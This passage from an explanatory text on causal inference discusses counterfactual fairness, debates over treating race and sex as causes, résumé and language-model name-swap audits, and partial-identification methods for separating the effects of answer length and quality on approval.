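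*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) computes such ranges for more complicated graphs by sampling causal models that fit the data. The resulting 95% intervals can be narrower than the full range and depend partly on which models the analyst considered likely beforehand, because different models can fit the data equally well.

They applied the method to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. African-American defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to receive a score above 5. Yet the counterfactual effect of race was zero, because the graph that Rho and colleagues derived from the data and some background assumptions contained no causal path from race to the score. In that graph, the whole gap came from unobserved common causes of race and the score.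 COMPAS was therefore fair with respect to race by Kusner and colleagues' definition. An analyst who regarded a defendant's neighborhood and schooling as effects of race would draw a different graph, and could reach the opposite conclusion from the same records.

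## Can race or sex be changed while everything else about a person stays the same?

The verdict on COMPAS depended on whether race affects a defendant's neighborhood and schooling. An analyst who draws an arrow from race to neighborhood assumes that they are separate variables and that an intervention could set the first. Philosophers, statisticians and legal scholars disagree about whether this makes sense. *Race, Causation, and Underdetermination* traces the disagreement to three claims that can't all be true:

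1. All causes can be manipulated.
2. Race is a cause.
3. Race cannot be manipulated.

Some researchers give up the first claim and accept that some causes cannot be manipulated. Others conclude that race is not a cause, or that it can be manipulated after all. The paper defends agnosticism, on the grounds that the social sciences have not produced enough evidence to decide whether race is a cause or whether it can be manipulated.

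### Attributes and treatments

Holland (2003), in *Causation and Race*, argues that researchers are wrong to interpret the "race effects" in a regression as causal. His 1986 slogan is "no causation without manipulation." He writes that causes are "experiences that units undergo and not attributes that they possess" (quoted in the course notes *Causes*).

The argument relies on potential outcomes. If nobody can describe, even in principle, what would give the same person another race, then that person's outcome as a member of the other race is undefined, and so is the effect of race. On this view, being a woman can't cause a good exam result, though coaching can. Holland still thinks race has a role in causal studies, because researchers can test whether a treatment such as coaching has a larger effect in one group than in another.

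*Causal Agnosticism about Race* points out that Holland does not specify what "manipulable" means. If it means feasible today, Holland's rule is too strict, since it would have excluded genes until recently. Kohler-Hausmann (2018), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, also warns against confusing practical objections with theoretical ones. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness through Causal Awareness*, side with Marini and Singer, who count both people's attributes and what happens to them as causes. But an analyst who calls race a cause must still decide which facts about a person to change in the comparison.

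Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, thinks what matters is whether race can vary independently of a person's other properties, not whether they would still be the same person with another race. If race can't vary independently, we can't distinguish race causing an outcome from race merely being evidence for it.

He adds that there are often too many possible interventions rather than too few. An experimenter could in principle change a person's appearance, how others see them, or whether they live in a society with racial disparities. These changes have different effects, so "changing race" is ambiguous, like "changing total cholesterol". Some of them are also irrelevant to the question being asked. A candidate who was refused a job last week isn't asking what would have happened if they had lived their whole life as a member of another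 race.

### When the effects are part of the category

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to drawing causal arrows from sex to its supposed effects. The usual diagram of the Berkeley admissions data has arrows from sex to choice of department, and from both to admission. It assumes *modularity*, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If so, the link between sex and these features is constitutive, and no intervention can separate them.

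They compare sex with religion. Suppose a diagram has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass", and someone intervenes so that all Catholics go to synagogue on Saturdays instead. Modularity implies that being Catholic would still mean the same thing and have the same other effects. They find this absurd, because practices like Mass help make Catholicism what it is.

Their argument about sex begins with a trait that has no social meaning:

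1. An admissions officer rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it is not the special wrong that we call discrimination.
2. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as a distinct type, rejecting them would become that kind of wrong.
3. So the social practices around a trait are what make acting on it discriminatory.
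4. A diagram that separates sex from those practices therefore separates it from what made its "direct effect" worth measuring.

They conclude that it is unclear why we should care how women would fare if they applied to mathematics as often as men do. In that world mathematics would no longer be a "male-y thing", so their results there might not show whether admissions are fair in our world.

This is a good argument about why sex discrimination matters, but it doesn't rule out measuring an effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual can be Catholic without going to Mass. Similarly, some women apply to mathematics departments, so the records contain both sexes in both kinds of department, and one more woman applying would not change what mathematics means to society. Their objection is stronger against interventions on everyone at once. It also affects how we interpret the result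 for one applicant, because an admissions officer may be responding partly to how unusual it is for a woman to apply to mathematics.

### Two ways to change an employee's sex

In a 2020 decision quoted in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), the US Supreme Court described a test for discrimination: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." The case concerned whether the federal ban on sex discrimination in employment protects gay employees. Suppose an employer fires a man for being married to a man. Weinberger reports, from work by Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman, that there are two ways to apply the test:

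| | Employee | Spouse | Same-sex marriage | Fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual case | man | man | yes | yes |
| Change sex, keep the spouse | woman | man | no | no |
| Change sex, keep the orientation | woman | woman | yes | yes |

Only the first comparison implies sex discrimination. By definition, any two of the three facts about the marriage determine the third, as with LDL, HDL and total cholesterol, so nobody can change the employee's sex and keep both of the others. The Court ruled for the employees, which fits the first comparison. Weinberger agrees with Kohler-Hausmann that facts about the employee can't settle which comparison is right. The answer depends on whether sexual orientation is part of the social category of sex, and on why the law protects people from sex discrimination.

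### Which theory of race?

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what a developer has in mind when evaluating the sentence "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." They consider three views of race:

- *Biological essentialism* treats race as a small set of inherited types. Changing it would then mean changing something like a physical trait, but they regard this view as scientifically outdated.
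- *Racial skepticism* denies that races exist, so there is nothing to change.
- *Social constructivism* holds that history and power created racial categories. Kasirzadeh and Smart think that race in this sense is arguably not open to counterfactual change outside the struggle against injustice.

They conclude that counterfactual fairness may fit only the first view, which they reject. They also reject Kusner and colleagues' suggestion that researchers could study perceived race instead, arguing that people don't agree on what race is and so don't share one perception of it.

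The weak step in Kasirzadeh and Smart's argument is their treatment of constructivism. Money is a social construct too, but a bank can still test how an applicant's income affects a decision. An experimenter only needs to know how the people making the decisions classify applicants, which a survey can measure, and doesn't need everyone to agree on a theory of race. Kasirzadeh and Smart also describe counterfactual fairness as holding everything except race fixed, but the definition lets whatever race affects change with it.

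Their practical advice still holds despite these objections. They list questions for developers to answer, including what the developers take race to be, whom they consulted, and what justifies keeping almost everything else about a person the same. Two developers could answer differently and build different counterfactual versions of Nora from the same record.

### Changing a part, or something related

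Maya Sen and Omar Wasow start from constructivism and reach a more optimistic conclusion. They describe race as a "bundle of sticks", a collection of elements. An experiment can change some of these elements even if it can't change the whole bundle. Wasow and Sen (2025), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, raise the possibility of experiments that treat race as skin color or as perception. Such experiments would have a definite treatment. But the effect of one element is not the effect of race, and the effects of the separate elements needn't sum to the effect of race if employers respond to combinations of them.

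Weinberger objects that the bundle view doesn't explain why experimenters choose the changes they do. If a name were just one part of race, any change of name would seem to qualify, yet experimenters change names to alter what an employer infers about race. He considers a name a proxy for race rather than a part of it.

VanderWeele and Robinson suggest reinterpreting the estimate. As Madras and colleagues summarize the idea, an estimated effect of race can stand for an intervention on other variables related to race, provided that certain assumptions about those variables hold. Here is an invented example with rates of an illness:

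| | Poor neighborhoods | Other neighborhoods | Share living in poor neighborhoods | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 26% | 10% | 25% | 14% |
| Group 1 | 30% | 14% | 75% | 26% |

If group 1 were spread across neighborhoods as group 0 is, its rate would be 0.25·30 + 0.75·14 = 18%, and the gap would shrink from 12 points to 4. If neighborhoods cause the difference, this 8-point reduction is the effect of a change that a housing policy could attempt, and defining it doesn't require imagining a change in anyone's race.

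The other 4 points would remain after the move and may reflect doctors' behavior, pollution at work or anything else that differs between the groups. Calling them "the effect of race" would bring back the original problem. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also doubt that equalizing neighborhoods would leave the meaning of race unchanged, so the 4 points might change under a policy that large.

### Names as proxies

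Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, separate a protected attribute A from its proxies, such as a person's name, appearance or the language they speak at home. Interventions on race are hard to conceive, but an intervention on a proxy P is more manageable. A prediction R shows no proxy discrimination if

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′

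Suppose that P is 1 for a name typical of a certain group and 0 for any other name. Past employers gave fewer jobs to people with such names, so years of experience follow

X = 10 − 2A − 3P + N

where N is background variation. A model that scores applicants by X alone never sees the name, but the name still costs an applicant three points through lost experience. The score X + 3P equals 10 − 2A + N, which no longer depends on P. Like the fair car insurer, the model has to use the name to cancel its influence. Leaving the name out is enough only when names don't affect any of the other inputs.

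The score still depends on A through the term −2A. Kilbertus and colleagues accept this under what they call the benevolent view, which permits any influence of A that doesn't go through a proxy. Under the skeptical view, any influence of A is suspect unless it goes through a variable that someone has judged acceptable, such as department choice at Berkeley.

Kilbertus and colleagues admit that a proxy is formally just a variable affected by A that we choose to call a proxy. A company that lists names as proxies but not postal codes could therefore pass the test with a score that relies heavily on neighborhoods. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) adds that the criterion requires a valid causal graph. Without one, nobody would know that a name lowers the score by as much as losing three years of experience, rather than one.

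### Names as signals

Weinberger thinks résumé experiments test for race discrimination even though they never change anyone's race. Let C be a category such as race, S a signal of it such as a name, and Y the employer's response. In ordinary life, S takes the value s for people in category c and s′ for people in c′. The experimenter changes S from s to s′ and records the change in Y. Weinberger calls this a *signal manipulation*.

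He distinguishes it from an ordinary intervention, which cuts a variable off from its usual causes and so would destroy the information a name carries. Within the experiment, though, the random choice of a name is an ordinary intervention. The idea of a signal adds reasons for choosing these two names and for applying the result to race outside the experiment.

Greiner and Rubin had proposed a simpler account, in which the cause is the decision maker's perception of race. Weinberger agrees that this is close to what résumé experiments measure. But their account makes the analysis depend on who perceived the applicant's race and when, even though an experimenter doesn't need to know how many people read the résumé. Perceived race also can't replace race throughout a causal diagram, because this employer's perception didn't influence the applicant's schooling.

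Weinberger replies to Kohler-Hausmann using her example of an imaginary society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else must step off the sidewalk for them. She points out that people defer to the status, not the cape. Weinberger accepts this but thinks giving a Non-Royal a cape and stick is still a good test of whether people on the sidewalk treat the two groups differently. The test works because the cape reliably indicates status. The test does not show why Royals have privileges or whether they should.

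The method also applies to studies in which nobody alters a signal directly. Grogger and Ridgeway compared racial disparities in police traffic stops by day and by night. If officers can't see a driver's race in the dark, darkness blocks the signal, and a larger disparity by day is evidence that race influences whom they stop.

Signal manipulation becomes less useful when nearly everything a person does carries information about their race or sex. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man repeated Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman repeated Donald Trump's. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than they had disliked the original, and some asked why he smiled so much. Their reaction does not settle whether Clinton's sex hurt her, because audiences interpret a smile differently in men and women, and perhaps the actor should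 have smiled less. If every gesture needs adjusting, asking how Clinton would have fared as a man becomes hard to distinguish from asking how society treats male and female politicians in general. Weinberger accepts that such cases may have no clear causal interpretation. A written application is much easier to handle because the employer sees only a few signals.

### Résumé experiments

Bertrand and Mullainathan reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés, assigning the names at random. Résumés with distinctively white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with distinctively Black names.

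They also varied the quality of the résumés. Among résumés with white-sounding names, the better ones received nearly 30% more callbacks, but the benefit was smaller among those with Black-sounding names. Holland recommends looking for this kind of result, since an experimenter can change résumé quality and its effect differs by race.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of hearing from an employer by 2.1 percentage points. This gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies, and the fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts lost by Black applicants. As with the heart transplants in Zeus's family, the average gap between men and women was close to zero only because opposite effects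 canceled out, with some companies favoring men and others favoring women.

The smaller racial gap in the later study doesn't show that discrimination declined, because the employers, jobs and names were different.

### What else a name changes

A name can signal race to employers only if they associate it with a race. Weinberger reports that Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names from birth records and then surveyed people about them. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately Black names in the records, because respondents did not perceive them as Black.

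A name can also suggest age, a foreign birthplace or social class. One that was popular in the 1950s, for example, suggests an older applicant. Changing a name to change perceived race can therefore be a fat-handed intervention. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked people which race they associated with various names. Some, such as Jalen and Nia, were more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers, and others, such as DaShawn and Tanisha, were more common among the children of less educated Black mothers. People were less likely to perceive the first group of names as Black. So an experimenter who picks the clearest signals of race may also pick stronger signals of class.

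An invented example shows how this can distort an estimate. Two sets of Black names are compared with white names:

| | Rise in share of readers who perceive a Black applicant | Rise in share who perceive a poor background | Callback gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.9 points |
| Set 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.2 points |

If the two perceptions have separate effects r and c that add up, then

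0.9r + 0.6c = 3.9

0.6r + 0.2c = 2.2

and the solution is r = 3 and c = 2. An experimenter who used only the first set and attributed the whole gap to perceived race would calculate 3.9/0.9, or about 4.3 points. With one set of names there is one equation and two unknowns, so any split between race and class would fit.

Whether to separate race from class depends on why the employer thinks the applicant is poor. If the name DaShawn suggests poverty directly, the class effect distorts the estimate. If the employer assumes that Black applicants are poor, perceived race causes perceived class, and removing the class effect would hide part of the discrimination. Callback rates alone can't show which happened. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could add that a stereotype of poverty may be part of what race means in that society. Weinberger concedes that manipulating signals can't separate race from class,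 because choosing the signals already assumes some view of how the two differ.

### Name-swap audits of language models

Researchers now run similar audits on language models that screen applicants. An employer rarely considers the same résumé twice, but a model can score it under each name. An auditor can therefore observe both potential outcomes for a single résumé if the model's output is deterministic, or compare the probabilities of each outcome under the two names if the output varies from run to run.

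In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores. At a given cutoff, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

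In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that the measured difference between groups depends on the rest of the prompt. In simple tests, an instruction to avoid bias could remove most of the difference. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favoring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models they tested included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

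The studies disagree about Black men, but they used different prompts, résumés and decisions, and mostly different models. Each measures how certain names affect a certain model in a certain context, so a company should test the model and prompt it uses, with several names for each group.

Removing names from applications might not prevent bias. Karvonen and Marks found that models also inferred race or sex from details such as college affiliations, and that the models' written reasoning did not reveal the resulting bias. An audit that changes only the name may also underestimate the bias if the college still indicates the applicant's original race, because the model then receives conflicting signals.

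Karvonen and Marks reduced the differences to below 2.5% in every setting by neutralizing directions in the models' internal states that correlate with race and sex. This is evidence that the edit works in those settings, but these directions may also carry information about class or age, as names do.

### What an audit establishes

Researchers who disagree about whether race is a cause can still agree that changing the names changed the callbacks. They interpret Bertrand and Mullainathan's gap of 3.2 points differently:

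| Position | What the gap measures |
|---|---|
| Holland | the effect of a treatment, the name, on employers |
| The bundle view | the effect of one element of race |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | proxy discrimination based on names |
| Weinberger | an effect of race, transmitted by one of its signals |
| Hu and Kohler-Hausmann | a response to what race means in this society, not to race on its own |
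| Kasirzadeh and Smart | nothing definite about race until the researcher states a theory of race |

Under any of these readings, an employer who wants to treat the two sets of résumés alike has a reason to act. The differences between the readings matter more for claims about the total effect of race on employment, which the audit did not measure.

Because the résumés in an audit differ only in the name, the audit leaves out every difference that arose before the application. Suppose a job calls for a certificate that 70% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 hold. The employer ignores names and calls back 10% of applicants with the certificate and 2% of those without it. An audit would find no gap, but among real applicants the callback rates would be 7.6% for group 0 and 5.2% for group 1. If training schools had turned away members of group 1 because of their race, this 2.4-point gap would result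 from discrimination by the schools, not by the employer.

An article in Phenomenal World (2020) explains that researchers intend the "direct effect" of race to capture something beyond background disparities in housing, education and health. Weinberger acknowledges that this relies on the moral assumption that an employer who considers qualifications is not thereby discriminating, even if race affected who obtained them. That assumption is reasonable when the job requires the qualification, but harder to defend when the qualification has little to do with the work.

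## What can be asked instead when two variables cannot be separated?

Researchers can't change an applicant's race, but they can change the name on a résumé and measure the effect of that instead. Statisticians have developed other substitutes for estimating the effect of one variable with the other held fixed. An analyst can report a range instead of a single number, study a smaller change, change both variables together, or ask what else would have been different if one variable had been different.

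Suppose graders approve or reject answers to users' questions. They have seen only long good answers, of which they approve 80%, and short bad ones, of which they approve 30%. We want to know how much length contributes to approval.

### Bounds

Nobody has seen a long bad answer, so the approval rate for such answers could be anything from 0% to 100%. Assumptions can narrow this range:

| Assumptions | Approval of long bad answers | Effect of length on a bad answer |
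|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | −30 to +70 points |
| Quality never lowers approval | 0–80% | −30 to +50 points |
| Neither quality nor length lowers approval | 30–80% | 0 to +50 points |

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity *partially identified* if the observed distribution is compatible with several values of it. More data of the same kind would make the 80% and 30% figures more precise but would not narrow the gap between them.

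Short good answers are missing too. Without assumptions, length could change the approval of a good answer by −20 to +80 points. If half of all answers are good, the average effect of length is therefore between −25 and +75 points. Charles Manski and James Robins independently derived worst-case bounds of this kind. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) points out that they always include zero, so they can never show that length matters. The bounds are still half as wide as the range possible without data, −100 to +100.

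Worst-case bounds are more useful when few cases are missing. To estimate the approval rate if every answer were long, an analyst can fill in the lowest and then the highest possible value wherever there are no data, as *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) describes. The width of the resulting range is

share of cases without data × (highest possible outcome − lowest possible outcome)

In the example, half of the cases have no data, so the range is 50 points wide, from 40% to 90%. If only 5% had no data, the range would be five points wide.

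Stronger assumptions give narrower bounds but less credible conclusions, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports that researchers in this field are usually advised to accept that they can't draw a stronger conclusion if well-supported assumptions leave a wide range. The assumption that length never lowers approval is doubtful, because some of the reward models described earlier penalized verbose answers. The lower limit of zero in the table's last row comes from that assumption, so it is not evidence that length does no harm.

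Data can sometimes contradict a set of assumptions. If graders approved only 20% of long good answers, the assumptions in the last row would require the approval rate for long bad answers to be both at most 20% and at least 30%, so at least one of the assumptions would be false. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes the same kind of refutation for other assumptions that economists use.

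### Limiting how fast the outcome can change

Another way to narrow the range is to assume that similar cases have similar outcomes. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, use a limit of the form

|μ(c) − μ(c′)| ≤ L · distance between c and c′

where μ is the average outcome, c is a combination without enough data, c′ is one with plenty, and L is the most that the outcome can change per unit of distance.

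Suppose bad answers do occur at lengths of up to 200 words, where graders approve 35% of them. If 100 extra words can change approval by at most 10 points, the rate for bad answers of 400 words is between 15% and 55%. Suppose also that graders approve 60% of mediocre answers of 400 words, and that the step from mediocre to bad can change approval by at most 15 points. Then the rate is also between 45% and 75%, so it must be between 45% and 55%.

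The result depends on L, which the data can't confirm for combinations nobody has observed, so Koo and colleagues vary L in a sensitivity analysis. They applied their method to pesticide exposure among women in California's Salinas Valley, where five of the seven pesticide classes had pairwise correlations between 0.70 and 0.88. For one shift in exposure with little support in the data, the bounds led to a different conclusion about the risk of high blood pressure than an analysis that assumed overlap.

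### Small shifts

An analyst can also ask what would happen if each answer were slightly longer than it is now. A *modified treatment policy* is a rule d that turns a case's actual value A into a new value d(A, X), where X stands for the variables held fixed. Its effect is

E[Y(d(A, X))] − E[Y]

Díaz, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Non-parametric causal effects based on longitudinal modified treatment policies*, give the example of raising or lowering an exposure by a given amount. They point out that researchers can design such rules to satisfy overlap, which requires that whenever an exposure a occurs with covariates x, the new exposure d(a, x) also occurs with x. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) explains that this condition is weaker than the usual one, because the new value can depend on the case's current one. For example, adding 20 words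 to each answer requires only slightly longer answers of the same quality, whereas setting every answer to 300 words requires 300-word answers of every quality.

Here is a version of the example in which length varies a little at each level of quality:

| Quality | Words | Approval | Approval with 20 more words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 30% | 32% |
| Bad | 120 | 32% | 34% |
| Bad | 140 | 34% | no data |
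| Good | 300 | 80% | 81% |
| Good | 320 | 81% | 82% |
| Good | 340 | 82% | no data |

*Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2023) notes that a uniform shift always moves some cases at the edge of the data to values without support. One remedy is to change only the cases whose new value has support. If the six groups are equally common and quality is the only other thing that matters, this rule raises average approval by (2 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/6, or one point.

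The graders have seen every kind of answer used in that calculation, but it gives no information about a bad answer of 340 words. Koo and colleagues also warn that redefining an intervention to fit the data changes the scientific question. A developer who plans to lengthen every answer needs to know about the two groups that the rule does not change. If each level of quality had only one length, no shift in length alone, however small, would have support in the data.

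### Changing the odds

Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, proposes a similar idea for treatments that a person either receives or does not. Let π be the probability that a case with certain characteristics receives the treatment. The intervention multiplies the odds of treatment by a number δ, which changes the probability to

q = δπ / (δπ + 1 − π)

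With δ = 1.5, a probability of 25% becomes 33% and a probability of 5% becomes 7.3%. Probabilities of 0% and 100% stay the same, so the method doesn't require overlap. Bonvini, McClean and colleagues emphasize this advantage in *Incremental causal effects* (2021).

We can add some mediocre answers to the original example. Half of them are long, with an approval rate of 60%, and half are short, with a rate of 50%. Setting δ to 1.5 raises the share of long answers among them from 50% to 60%, and their average approval from 55% to 56%. It changes nothing for the good answers, which are always long, or for the bad ones, which are always short.

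Without the mediocre answers, the estimated effect would be exactly zero for every δ, even if length had a large effect on approval. Analysts should therefore report how many cases the intervention can move. Kennedy describes such effects as more descriptive than prescriptive. They show how outcomes would vary with gradual changes, such as judges becoming slightly more lenient, but are less useful for recommending the best treatment.

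### One effect for the whole bundle

If two variables always move together, an analyst can change both and report a single joint effect:

E(Y | do(x1 = a′, x2 = b′)) − E(Y | do(x1 = a, x2 = b))

Only the two combinations in the formula have to occur. For the combined tablet, raising both doses by one unit raises the response by w + (1 − w) = 1, so the joint effect is the same for every w that fits the records. In the approval example, replacing short bad answers with long good ones raises approval by 50 points, provided the two groups don't differ in anything else that affects approval, such as question difficulty.

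Pollution researchers often study joint effects because people breathe many chemicals at once. In *Causal Analysis of Air Pollution Mixtures*, Antonelli and Zigler (2024) separate the part of an effect that the data can inform from the part that depends entirely on model extrapolation. A city deciding whether to close a power plant may need only the joint effect of the plant's pollutants, but a regulator who wants to limit one of those chemicals needs its separate effect, which a joint estimate does not provide.

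In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing attorneys compared legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. The better document was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so the attorneys' preference for it was a combined effect of length and quality. For 300 of the comparisons, the researchers had the model generate a new version of the weaker document that was longer than the excellent one by about the same margin as the original had been shorter. Attorneys then chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

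To divide the original advantage of 20.3 points over an even split, Yang and colleagues assumed that reversing the difference in length exactly reverses its effect:

70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

The solution is L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, which attributes about two thirds of the advantage to length. Even under this assumption, the 95% interval for length's share runs from about 44% to 94%.

If length can have different effects in the two comparisons, it could account for all of the original advantage or none of it. Let Q be the effect of quality, L1 the effect of length in the original comparison and L2 its effect in the reversed one. Even assuming that neither quality nor length counts against a document, the results fit both Q = 0, L1 = 20.3 and L2 = 6.3, and Q = 20.3, L1 = 0 and L2 = 26.6. Yang and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, that longer documents may contain more useful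 analysis and that generating a new version may change a document's quality.

### Backtracking

Suppose two riflemen always fire together because both obey a captain who passes on a court's orders. Both fire, and the prisoner dies. What would have happened if rifleman A had not fired? If an intervention had stopped A, perhaps by jamming A's rifle, B would still have fired and the prisoner would still have died. A *backtracking counterfactual* instead assumes that everyone follows the usual rules. A would then have held fire only if the court had given no order, so B would not have fired either and the prisoner would have lived.

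von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, give a general definition. An ordinary counterfactual keeps the background variables u and replaces an equation in the structural causal model. A backtracking counterfactual keeps all the equations and changes the background variables to new values u*, with a probability P(u* | u) that is usually higher for values closer to the original ones.

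Their main example has three variables, which we can call the effort behind an answer, its length and its score:

- effort = u_E
- length = effort + u_W
- score = effort + length + u_S

Here u_W is the writer's wordiness. An answer has effort 1, length 2 and score 2, so u_E = 1, u_W = 1 and u_S = −1. What if its length had been 3?

| Explanation of the extra length | Effort | Wordiness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
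| Someone set the length to 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The writer was wordier | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The writer made more effort | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Both, equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The last three rows are backtracking answers. If P(u* | u) is a normal distribution centered on the original values, the expected score is 3 + r/(1 + r), where r is its variance for effort divided by its variance for wordiness. The analyst has to choose r. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) proves that when the observed variables determine the background variables, as they do here, one backtracking solution always matches the intervention.

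Backtracking lets coupled variables change together, so it can't separate variables that a model ties together exactly. If the equations make two doses equal, there is no backtracking answer to what would have happened with unequal doses. Backtracking also can't show which variable causes which. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give three models, one where X causes Y, one where Y causes X, and one where both have a common cause, and all three have the same backtracking counterfactuals.

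Backtracking therefore suits questions about how something came about better than questions about what an action would do. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments in which people backtracked more when asked about the causes of an imagined event than when asked about its effects. *Transporting the Past* (2026) extends the method to models where the observed variables do not determine the background ones, and mentions retrospective explanation and some forms of fairness analysis as uses.

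Von Kügelgen and colleagues consider fairness a promising application because intervening on race or gender may not be meaningful. But analysts would still have to decide which alternative history is closest to a person's actual life, and they would dispute that instead of what to hold fixed. For example, they might disagree about whether an applicant of another race would have grown up in the same neighborhood.

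### When the text reveals the treatment

Researchers who use existing documents to study the effect of wording face a failure of overlap that may not be real. Suppose they want to know whether polite emails get faster replies, and need to adjust for other features of the emails, such as the topic. If they adjust for the whole text, they have nothing to compare, because no polite email has the same text as a rude one.

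Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, answer that the whole text doesn't need to stay fixed. They divide it into a part that depends only on politeness, such as the word "please," and a remainder R that depends at least partly on other attributes. Their estimand is the average, over the polite emails, of

E(Y | R, do(polite)) − E(Y | R, do(rude))

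This requires overlap only for the remainder:

0 < P(polite | R) < 1

If this condition holds, the original violation was only apparent. The violation is real if, for example, every email about mortgages is rude and every other email is polite, because the topic alone is then enough to tell the tone.

Gui and Veitch's method does not require anyone to mark the two parts by hand. It trains a language model to predict the outcome for each text as if the text were polite and as if it were rude, then adjusts for these two predictions. In principle, this leaves out details that reveal only the tone. They tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes and a true effect of 0 or 1. Its average bias was at most 0.114 in every setting, while a simpler method that relied on the predictions alone had a bias of up to 0.563. However, the new method's 95% confidence intervals contained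 the true effect only 57% to 87% of the time.

*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) later reported less favorable results from applying the method to other Amazon reviews, with positive or negative sentiment as the treatment. The estimated probability of positive sentiment was between 10% and 90% for only about 2% to 6% of the reviews, so the language model was still using sentiment words to tell the groups apart. Hiding those words during training raised that share to between 87% and 98%.

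Removing everything that predicts sentiment would also remove confounders. If books get better reviews than films and also sell better, the analyst has to keep the product category to adjust for it. In another simulation, Neubrander and colleagues erased all linear traces of the treatment, and the estimates were the same as with no adjustment.

Length is harder to hide than sentiment, because every word contributes to it. The violation in the approval example is also real, since quality alone determines length. Actual answers are a mixed case, because an answer with twenty facts can't be very short, but almost any answer could be wordier.

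Researchers can check whether length and content can be separated by predicting whether an answer is long from its content alone, for example from a list of its facts. Neubrander and colleagues prove that if this prediction is wrong 1% of the time, at most 10% of answers can have between a 10% and 90% chance of being long given their content.

### Which question fits which need

For answer length, each approach serves a different purpose:

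| Approach | Question about length | Who might need the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | Which effects are compatible with the records? | An auditor who can't collect new answers |
| Small shift | What if answers were 20 words longer, where such answers exist? | A developer making a slight change to a length limit |
| Changed odds | What if long answers became somewhat more common? | A team that expects a gradual change in style |
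| Joint effect | What if long good answers replaced short bad ones? | A company choosing between two language models |
| Backtracking | What else would probably have differed if this answer had been longer? | An engineer investigating one low score |
| Adjusting for part of the text | How do long and short answers with similar content compare? | A researcher with a large archive of varied answers |

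A developer who wants to remove length bias from a reward model needs the effect of length at equal quality over the whole range of lengths. In the approval example, only bounds address this, and a range of 0 to 50 points is too wide to set a correction. The developer would do better to write some long bad answers for graders to judge, which would supply the missing combination as counterfactual training pairs do. If graders approved 40 out of 100, the 95% interval for the approval rate would be about 30% to 50%, instead of the earlier 30% to 80%. The developer would still have to decide whether to lengthen the answers with repetition, padding or new detail.

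No experiment can produce a combination that a definition rules out. If total cholesterol is defined as the sum of LDL and HDL, no patient can have an LDL of 105, an HDL of 55 and a total of 200, so there is no risk to estimate or bound for such a patient. Researchers can still estimate a joint effect, such as the effect of diet A on all three measures. Bounds do make sense for the approval rate of long bad answers, because that rate is well defined but unknown.
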